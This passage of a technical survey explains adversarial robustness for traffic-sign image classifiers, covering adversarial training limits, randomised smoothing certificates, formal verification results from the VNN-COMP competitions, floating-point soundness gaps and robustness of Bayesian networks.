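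To predict how far this approach could go, they trained networks of eight sizes on data sets of different sizes and quality and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images statistically identical to real ones, it is

loss ≈ 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A second formula converts the loss into robust accuracy:

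accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With 300 million weights and 300 million perfect images, the predicted accuracy is about 77%. Using ten times as many of each would take 100 times as much computation and raise the accuracy to about 82%. Even with unlimited weights and images, the loss stays at 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

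The limit is extrapolated far beyond any network trained in the study, so the exact figure is uncertain. The finding that each further gain requires a lot of resources is better supported, because the formula accurately predicted results for data sets not used to fit it. A more efficient training method could change both the limit and the resources required.

### Images that people also misread

People might also make some of the remaining 10% of errors. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified and showed them to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images. If the three people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

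The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A change of 8 levels per value can apparently make one animal look like another in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

This was a small study, and its participants knew the research. The attack was designed to fool the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed to fool them. The study does show that the standard test treats some reasonable answers as errors. Fewer attacked images might become ambiguous if they showed traffic signs, which use large, simple shapes and strong colours, but the study did not test signs.

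### Changes outside the trained budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for one set of changes, S. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it classified 89.3% of the test images correctly under their strongest attack. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the attack's budget slightly above 0.3. *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Khan, Sha and colleagues, 2019) also cites work in which networks trained with one budget did not resist attacks with another.

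Protection can extend to some kinds of change not used in training. The digit network kept fairly good accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 4.5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, that budget changes each pixel by only 0.16, well within the per-pixel limit used in training. With the same L2 budget, an attacker could instead turn about 20 pixels from black to white, which far exceeds that limit. PGD may not have found these concentrated changes, so good accuracy under PGD is weak evidence that the network would resist them.

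A sticker changes a small part of the image by a large amount. A black sticker on the white letters of a stop sign can change pixels by over 25 times the usual budget. Engineers can add simulated stickers to S, the set of perturbations used in training, but they have to decide which sizes, positions and lighting to include. An attacker can still use a projector or a larger sticker.

### How randomised smoothing works

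Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, uses the original network to classify each copy and returns the most common answer. Engineers first train the original network on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones may misclassify most of the noisy copies.

Li and colleagues describe a procedure that also checks whether a vote is too close. It takes the votes for the two most common classes and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both classes were equally probable. If this probability is above a threshold, the classifier gives no answer. With a threshold of 0.1%, a vote of 70 to 30 produces an answer, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. For a vote of 60 to 40, the probability is about 6%, so the classifier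 gives no answer. A car that uses this method needs a safe way to respond when that happens.

The guarantee uses p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If p is above one half, the majority answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and R is the certified radius. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard Gaussian variable has a 99% chance of falling below 2.33.

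The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the image. If p is 0.99, at least 99% of the cloud lies in the region that the network classifies as "stop". An attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud. For a given p, the attacker's best case is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack. With p at 0.99, that boundary is 2.33σ from the centre, and the attacker has to move the centre that far before half the cloud is on the other side. No other boundary shape would let a smaller move succeed, so the guarantee holds even though nobody knows the boundary's real shape.

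The same argument shows how fast the vote can deteriorate. After an attack of L2 size d, the share of copies classified as "stop" is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

With p = 0.99 and an attack of size σ, this is Φ(1.33), or about 91%.

### A worked certificate

If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p is 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image can alter each value by 0.58 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or less than half a brightness level out of 255.

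The certificate covers larger changes when fewer pixels are changed. For a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels, the same radius allows an average change of about 4 levels, which is still far too small to cover a black mark on a white letter.

The certified radius is also much smaller than the perturbation size that researchers commonly use in adversarial training. Changing every value in this image by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of about 12.2, which is 21 times the certified radius. Certifying that distance with p = 0.99 would require a σ of 5.2, and noise more than five times as large as the full range from black to white would hide the sign. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, the same change would require a σ of only about 0.75, which is still heavy noise but shows why certificates for small images can look much better.

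The value of p has to be estimated from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence, by the counting rule used earlier for noise failures. Showing that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies. The table gives the radius for σ = 0.25 when all the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound p | Certified L2 radius | Even change per value, 224-by-224 image |
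|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.25 levels |
| 688 | 0.990 | 0.58 | 0.38 levels |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 0.53 levels |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 0.63 levels |

More computation gives little improvement, since increasing the number of copies from 688 to 100,000 less than doubles the certified radius. The radius shrinks quickly as the copies disagree more, from about 0.32 at p = 0.9 to about 0.06 at p = 0.6. Raising σ increases the radius only if the network can still recognise the noisier images.

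A car that processed 30 frames per second, with 688 copies of each, would need more than 20,000 forward passes per second for a single sign. The manufacturer could certify the network in a laboratory and use fewer copies on the road, but the certificates would cover only the test images. The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so among a million certificates up to about 1,000 could be false.

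A certificate rules out a change of answer, but the certified answer may be wrong. It applies to the vote, so a single pass through the underlying network may still be easy to attack. Smoothing also depends on a sound random-number generator, because the proof fails if an attacker can predict or influence the noise.

The gap between noise and attack seen in linear classifiers also appears here. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically has an L2 size of about 97 on a 224-by-224 image, yet a network that handles 99% of such noise is certified only against attacks of size up to 0.58. Combining smoothing with adversarial training can increase this radius, and Dziedzic and Krishnan report that the combination gave the best provable results at the time of their paper. Methods that analyse a network's weights can also provide certificates, without sampling error.

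### Randomness without a certificate

Many defences add randomness without taking a certified vote. Some randomly resize the image, some add noise inside the network, and some draw new weights from a probability distribution for every answer, as a Bayesian neural network does. All of them aim to make a gradient from one query useless for the next.

Khan and colleagues tested random weights on a small network for handwritten digits. They trained both the average and the spread of each weight, and set a minimum spread so that the randomness would not disappear. The table shows accuracy on the test images.

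| Test | Fixed weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.59% | 97.87% |
| One-step gradient attack | 0% | 94.86% |
| DeepFool, a repeated gradient attack | 0% | 78.42% |
| LocalSearch, which uses only outputs | 0% | 88.89% |

Khan and colleagues describe these attacks as looking for small perturbations and typically stopping once the network gives a wrong answer. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary for one set of weights may be back on the correct side for the next, so the high scores may show only that the attacks stopped too early. Khan and colleagues did not try an attack that averages over the random weights. They also note that averaging several answers could improve ordinary accuracy but would reduce robustness. Averaging makes the answers more predictable, so this suggests that much of the protection came from unpredictability.

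Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) made a stronger case in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images during training and use, and their attacks averaged over 80 random draws at every step. They compared the results with those of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The noise levels in the table are standard deviations on a scale from −1 to 1.

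| Defence | No attack | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.32 | 87.6% | 56.6% | 51.2% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 82.4% | 58.7% | 48.9% |
| Laplace noise, 0.5 | 84.6% | 58.9% | 47.9% |

The larger noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points from the undefended network's 95.8%. It appeared to beat adversarial training by 13 points against PGD, but the undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy under PGD in these experiments, which suggests that the attack was weak. The advantage was only one or two points against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which reduced the undefended network to 3.4%. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results.

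They also prove a limit on the damage any attack can do. For a network whose output distribution changes by at most r (measured by a quantity called the Rényi divergence), they show that

loss of accuracy under attack ≤ 1 − e^(−r) · E[e^(−H)],

where H is the entropy of the network's random answers. More noise makes r smaller but H larger, so it helps in one way and hurts in the other. The bound can be very loose. With no attack at all, r is zero and the true loss of accuracy is zero. If H is 0.3 for every image, however, the formula still allows a loss of 26 percentage points. The measured accuracies were much higher than the bound guarantees, so most of the claimed robustness depends on the strength of the attacks.

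### Attacks that allow for the noise

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared many defences that alter the image before classification. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, all of them worked about equally well, restoring accuracy from zero to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Methods with no randomness, such as compressing the image or reducing its number of colours, did as well as random noise, and only the size of the change mattered. The attackers' perturbations apparently worked only at very precise values, so any small disturbance could undo them.

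An attacker can respond by moving the image further past the boundary, so that the defence's disturbance no longer brings it back. The attacker does not need to know which defence is in use. Dziedzic and Krishnan designed perturbations against Laplace noise and tested them on other defences. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 23.8% with Gaussian noise and from 91.6% to 39.2% with uniform noise. These attacks adjusted to the assumed noise only once, and accuracy fell to zero when the number of adjustments was unlimited. Li and colleagues report that later researchers also defeated random resizing and padding, using strong attacks that relied on the network's weights.

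Noise works better as a defence if it is also added during training. RobustNet, a design from 2018, adds noise before every convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across the whole image) during both training and use. When Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked it with PGD and averaged each gradient over ten random draws of the noise, its accuracy fell by only about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had less and less effect.

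Training with noise may move the boundary away from the images, or it may make the gradients so variable that the attack fails to find a good direction. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that RobustNet does hide its gradients to some extent. An attack that uses only the predicted class doesn't settle the question either, because it follows the boundary, which here moves with every query.

An evaluator can increase the number of noise draws until accuracy stops falling, and try perturbations designed on a noise-free version of the network. The remaining accuracy is still an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest attack. If a manufacturer already plans to run the network many times per image, it can use those passes for a certified vote, which gives a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks the evaluator tried.

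## Proving that no small perturbation changes the answer

A smoothing certificate applies to a vote over many noisy copies of an image rather than to the network's own answer, and because the copies are sampled, there is a small chance that the certificate is false. Engineers can avoid both limitations by analysing the network itself with a verifier, a program that checks mathematical claims about networks. Given all the network's weights and a set of allowed changes to one image, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every allowed version of the image.

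### Robustness around one image

A network is locally robust at an image if it answers correctly for every version of that image within the budget ε. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, express this as

f(x′; θ) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct class. A single x′ with a different answer refutes the claim.

The maximal safe radius is the distance from the image to the nearest input that changes the network's answer. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this radius, and a proof gives a lower bound. Better attacks and better proofs narrow the gap between the two bounds.

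Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the example of a photograph of a German "keep right" sign. A search with guaranteed bounds showed that no change with an L2 size of up to 1.463 alters the network's answer, and the smallest successful attack had a size of about 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers turning any two values from black to white (a size of √2 ≈ 1.41), but not three (√3 ≈ 1.73), so it covers almost no visible stickers.

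### Sound and complete methods

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and every violation it reports is real. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the network is robust, because its estimate of the possible outputs is too wide.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier PyRAT, which is complete for ReLU networks if it has enough time. With a deadline, even a complete verifier may stop without reaching a verdict.

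Verification can take a very long time because each ReLU unit has two modes. It either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to maximise. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Units that stay in one mode for every allowed image need no separate cases. Small budgets leave more units in one mode, which is one reason they are easier to verify.

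A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in every case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems made by converting logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each formula is a 3-SAT problem, a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to make every clause true by setting each variable to 0 (false) or 1 (true).

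One ReLU unit can check a clause such as "a or b or not c". ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that makes this clause false, and 0 for the other seven combinations. A network that adds up one such unit per clause outputs zero exactly when all the clauses are true. Extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding whether the output can be zero is then the same as deciding whether all the clauses can be true at once. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every large 3-SAT problem in a practical time. No known algorithm can do this, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

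This argument concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 of these formulas, which had up to 100 variables, within a limit of about 100 seconds each.

### Three bounds for one network

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a small network to illustrate the methods. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and part of it computes

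z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y1 = ReLU(z1 + 3z2).

Suppose that an engineer wants to prove that y1 never exceeds 7.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 2. This gives z1 + 3z2 an upper bound of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, which does not prove the claim. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic ignores the connection between z1 and z2. They cannot both be 2 at once, since z1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1 and z2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1.

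Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For an input a between −2 and 2, the line a/2 + 1 is never below ReLU(a) and touches it at both ends. This gives

z1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
z2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1,

and therefore

z1 + 3z2 ≤ 2x1 − x2 + 4.

The right-hand side is largest at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, where it equals 7, which proves the claim. The bound is still too high, because x1 + x2 is zero at that point, so z1 is zero, but the line allows z1 to be 1.

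Splitting into four cases, by the signs of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, removes the remaining error because the network is linear in each case.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | z1 + 3z2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 4x1 − 2x2 | 6 |
| Positive or zero | Negative | x1 + x2 | Just under 2 |
| Negative | Positive or zero | 3x1 − 3x2 | Just under 6 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

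The exact maximum of y1 is 6, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Splitting can therefore prove that y1 stays below 6.5, which the relaxation cannot do. For a false claim, such as y1 ≤ 5, splitting provides a counterexample.

More precise methods take more computation. Interval arithmetic needs two numbers per unit and about as much work as running the network twice. Linear relaxation expresses each bound in terms of the inputs, so one bound for a 224-by-224 colour image can have 150,528 coefficients, and the verifier needs bounds for every unit it relaxes. Full splitting doubles the number of cases for each unit that can be in either mode.

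Often a few well-chosen splits are enough. If the engineer splits only on the sign of x1 + x2 and relaxes z2, the bounds in the two cases are

2.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 3 and 1.5x1 − 1.5x2 + 3.

Both have a maximum of 6, so two cases give the exact answer. Splitting only on x1 − x2 leaves the bound at 7, because the error comes from z1. Choosing the right unit to split can therefore save a lot of work.

### How verifiers search

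Constraint solvers turn the network into a list of equations and inequalities. For a ReLU with input a between −2 and 2, output z and a switch b that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ 2b, z ≤ a + 2(1 − b).

The constraints force z to be 0 when b is 0 and to equal a when b is 1. The engineer adds the negation of the claim, here y1 > 7, and uses the solver to search for values that satisfy all the constraints. If no such values exist, the claim is true.

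Reluplex, a solver from 2017, lets values temporarily break some ReLU rules while it adjusts them, and splits a unit into two cases only after repeated repairs fail. It handled networks with 300 ReLU units, according to Kwiatkowska. Networks of that size that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions are still a standard test. Some of their properties originally took days to check. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property, though on newer hardware.

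Most leading verifiers now combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation passes intervals, lines or other simple shapes through the network, layer by layer. If the resulting bounds are too imprecise to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases, discards those it can prove and continues with the others. It can split the range of an input or split on whether a ReLU unit is active or inactive. Splitting inputs works well for an aircraft controller with five inputs, but rarely for an image with thousands.

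The verifier can also tighten the final bound by adjusting its lines. For an undecided ReLU with input a, any line αa with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, adjusts these slopes by gradient steps and uses a graphics processor to handle many cases at once.

A third approach uses the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the correct class leads by g and the lead can change by at most K per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than g/K can change the answer.

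In the small network, the weights before z1 and z2 stretch distances by at most √2, and those before y1 by at most √10. ReLU never increases a distance, so y1 changes by at most √20 ≈ 4.47 per unit of distance the input moves. Since y1 is zero when both inputs are zero, and the farthest inputs are √2 from that point, y1 is at most √40 ≈ 6.32. This bound is tighter than the one from the linear relaxation, but the method gives looser bounds for deep networks because it multiplies the layers' factors, even though the directions that successive layers stretch most seldom line up. If each of ten layers has a factor twice as large as the stretch that actually occurs, the final estimate is 1,024 times too large.

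The game-based search that produced the limits for the "keep right" sign also relies on a Lipschitz constant. It checks points on a grid fine enough to rule out a change of answer between them. One search lowers the upper limit by finding closer adversarial examples, while another raises the lower limit. Engineers can stop at any time and keep the limits reached so far, but the lower limit is valid only if the assumed constant is large enough.

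### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same problems and on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Problem set | Weights | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
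|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

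The overall share of 93.8% is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the problems come from one set, which uses text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in that set, and without that set its share falls to 90.9%. But the organisers of some image sets removed problems that a simple method could prove, which makes those sets harder than a random selection.

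How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its verification problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformer problems allow every pixel value to change by one brightness level, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to a car manufacturer, and no verifier proved any property. The three networks, trained on German signs, store most of their weights as −1 or 1 to save memory and energy. They classified between 81.5% and 96.5% of ordinary test images correctly. The proposers chose three images for each network and perturbation limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, evidently in brightness levels, which makes 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. The networks use units that jump from −1 to 1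 when their input crosses zero, so a tiny uncertainty in a unit's input can produce its full range of outputs. A manufacturer that wants proofs would do better to choose a network design that verifiers can handle.

Some training methods make proofs easier by including computed bounds in the training loss. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. One CIFAR-10 network classified 57.19% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35.49% at a budget of 8 levels. It ran out of time on another 1.34%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 73.71% of images correctly under attack at the same budget, but that figure is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

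For a smaller budget of 2 levels, a wider network had 85.37% ordinary accuracy and 60.28% proved accuracy, with 14.33% of inputs undecided. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. Faster verifiers could narrow this range without changing the network.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. In the competition, a tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually didn't know the right answer. They penalised a false proof only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, so the number of known errors is a lower limit on the actual number.

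The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but other tools had little chance of exposing a false proof because the benchmark's proposers had already removed every image for which a strong attack succeeded. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problem sets.

One set deliberately contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer on it, and another verifier, NeuralSAT, gave eight. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and had no known errors. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. A manufacturer could then rely on a small checker instead of a large, complicated verifier.

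### One copy, one image, one set of changes

A proof applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier, it has to run the verifier again, and the result may be quite different even if only the seed has changed. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also note that a failed proof does not show engineers how to repair the network, so they may need to retrain it.

A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Proofs for 1,000 test photographs do not extend to the next photograph a car takes, although they support a statistical estimate for similar images. Verifying each image on the road is impractical for now, because at 30 frames per second a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, while the harder proofs take minutes.

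The set of changes a proof covers is often its greatest limitation. An L-infinity budget is easy to write down, but it does not describe a sticker. An engineer could instead let every pixel in a small square take any colour. A 10-by-10-pixel square on a 64-by-64-pixel image has 300 free values in each of 3,025 positions. Such wide ranges give loose bounds, and the set still leaves out larger stickers and other shapes. Rain is harder to describe, because drops bend light from other parts of the scene and no simple formula covers every pattern of drops.

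Verification is easier for some changes in lighting. If every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount, a single variable describes the whole change, but shadows, glare and headlights need many more. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list lighting and the movement of objects among the unsolved challenges in verification.

### Camera movement and control

MetaRoom, a set of problems in the competition, covers small movements of an indoor camera. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of each scene to calculate what the camera would record from slightly different positions. The verifier receives the lowest and highest value of each pixel across those positions. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6.

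The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres forward or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A car at 30 metres per second covers 0.01 millimetres in a third of a microsecond. Because the pixel ranges let each pixel vary independently, they also include many images that no camera position would produce. A proof is still valid for the real movements, but a counterexample may be one of these impossible images.

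A generator network can describe more complex changes with a few variables. In one set of problems, a generator slants handwritten digits and a classifier reads them. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs. In another set, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the chosen value when the distance and four variables for the surroundings change slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these 21 properties and refuted 12. Such proofs cover only the images that the generator can draw, so they apply to real camera images only to the extent that the generator is realistic.

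One set of problems applies the same technique to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator produces the image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two variables for the surroundings, so the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands. Each property requires the steering output to stay close to a simple linear formula. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 such properties and refuted the other.

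These proofs cover only one steering decision. To prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, a verifier would have to calculate all the positions that the decision could lead to, feed them back into the network and repeat this for every step. Each calculation slightly overestimates the range of positions, and the excess can grow with every step.

Instead of following the steps one by one, engineers can look for a quantity that falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If it falls from every state in a region around the target, the system settles at the target. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 properties of this kind for a simulated quadrotor drone and refuted the other 12. The drone had no camera, and its controller received six numbers describing the drone's state. A small neural network approximated the physics of flight, so the proofs apply to a real drone only if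 that approximation is accurate enough.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but a car's processor rounds its results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes the resulting false certificates, where a verifier certifies an input as robust although the deployed network classifies a nearby input differently. Rounding inside the verifier can cause errors too.

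Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this gap can be exploited. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Such a detector could use the sum (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000, which comes out as 0 instead of 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A supplier could hide a detector in a network, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not reveal it. A network is unlikely to contain one by accident, so for a manufacturer that trains its own classifier the main concern is answers very close to a boundary.

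The competition's organisers had the same problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the allowed set. In 2026 the altered input had to lie within the allowed set, with no tolerance. A tool still received points if the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

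A safety margin can close the gap for ordinary networks. The proof must show that the correct class always leads by more than twice the largest rounding error in a score. The limit on that error must also be proven, because ordinary tests may miss the worst case. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* presents a verifier that accounts for rounding in both the network's calculations and its own. The stricter check only slightly reduced the share of test images with a correct and certified answer, except on the CIFAR-10 models.

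## When weights and inputs are both uncertain

A noise test and a verifier's proof each apply to one set of weights. Engineers face uncertainty in both weights and inputs if they haven't yet chosen which trained copy to ship, or if they want the car to combine several. If tests with several copies and many noisy frames of one sign give an error rate of 25%, the right remedy depends on how much of the error comes from differences between the copies and how much comes from noise in the frames.

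### Splitting the variance for one sign

Let q be the share of noisy frames of the sign that one copy misreads. Each answer is either right or wrong, so its variance within that copy is q(1 − q). Over all the copies that training might produce, the law of total variance gives

total variance = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The average of q(1 − q) comes from run-time noise, and the variance of q comes from differences between copies. The table shows three sets of four copies, and each set has an overall error rate of 25%.

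| Error rates of the four copies | Variance within copies | Variance between copies |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% | 0.135 | 0.0525 |

The total is always 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so only the split distinguishes the three sets.

If each copy misreads a quarter of the frames, and its errors are independent from frame to frame, a majority vote over five frames cuts its error rate from 25% to about 10%, and a vote over 15 frames cuts it to about 2%. A less noisy camera would also help, but switching to another copy would not. Combining the four copies on a single frame helps only if they misread different frames.

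If one copy always misreads the sign and the other three never do, voting over frames does not help a car with the bad copy. A vote among all four copies is always right, and testing each copy on this sign would identify the bad one. A manufacturer that picks one copy at random for its whole fleet has a 25% chance that every car will misread the sign every time.

Engineers have to estimate q from a limited number of frames, which makes equally good copies look different. If each copy has a true error rate of 25% and is tested on 100 frames, its measured error rate will typically be off by about four percentage points. To correct for this, engineers can divide the variance within copies by the number of frames per copy and subtract the result from the observed variance between copies.

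Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, apply the same law to test scores of networks that predict numbers. They repeated training 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes, with new samples of data each time. With some methods, more data made the score less repeatable over part of the range of sizes. In the worst case, on data about bicycle hire in Seoul, a single run came within 10% of the average score only 5.9% of the time. These peaks in variability came mainly from differences between training runs, and a modified training loss substantially reduced them.

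### The probability that a sampled network is robust

An attacker chooses the worst change in the set S, so an average over random frames no longer describes the danger, but the weights can still have a probability distribution. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced a measure that treats the weights as random and the input as adversarial. Probabilistic robustness is

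Pr over θ [ f(x + δ; θ) = y for every δ in S ].

A value of 0.9 means 90% of the networks drawn from the distribution have no adversarial example within the budget around this image. The worst perturbation may differ between networks.

The distribution comes from Bayesian training, which starts with a broad distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to favour weights that fit the training data. The result, called the posterior, is impractical to compute exactly for a neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates it with a long chain of sampled weights, which becomes more accurate as the chain grows but is too slow for large networks. Variational inference usually fits a separate bell curve to each weight. Monte Carlo dropout trains an ordinary network with dropout and keeps the dropout on during use.

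Cardelli and colleagues' method estimates the probability of robustness by repeatedly drawing a set of weights and checking whether the resulting fixed network is robust. The maximum number of draws follows the same formula as SAVER's DKW method. For a tolerance of 0.075 and a 7.5% risk of a larger error, it is 292. About 180 draws are enough if the probability is close to 0 or 1, so the program recalculates the required number after every draw and stops once it has enough.

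Each sampled network must be verified separately, so Cardelli and colleagues used the full method only on a small task, telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 with changes allowed in only one part of the image. They also trained a network with about 4.3 million weights to distinguish two kinds of German traffic sign, with an accuracy of about 92%. For this network, they replaced the verifier with gradient attacks, each designed for one sampled network. An attack can miss adversarial examples, and the statistical guarantee covers only sampling error, so the results may overstate robustness no matter how many networks the program samples.

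In all the traffic-sign tests, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the highest robustness, but its accuracy was sometimes lower than that of the other two methods. On the small digit task, Monte Carlo dropout behaved almost like a single fixed network, with robustness falling sharply from 1 to 0 as the budget grew. Probabilistic robustness therefore depends on the posterior approximation as well as the data and architecture.

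### Bounds that cover all the weights

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the statistical estimate with bounds that have no sampling error. They contrast these with the bounds of Cardelli and colleagues and of Michelmore and colleagues, which hold only with a chosen probability. The 2019 study by Michelmore and colleagues concerned Bayesian controllers for end-to-end driving, which turn camera images directly into driving commands, so the safe outputs could be a range of steering angles. With the settings of Cardelli and colleagues, making an estimate for every frame at 30 frames per second could require 8,760 network checks per second.

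The method of Wicker and colleagues has four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights and surround it with a box, in which each weight can vary by a small margin.
2. Pass the whole box of weights and the whole set of allowed images through the network together, using interval arithmetic or linear relaxation.
3. If every possible output is correct, count the box as safe.
4. Add up the probabilities of the safe boxes, allowing for any overlap.

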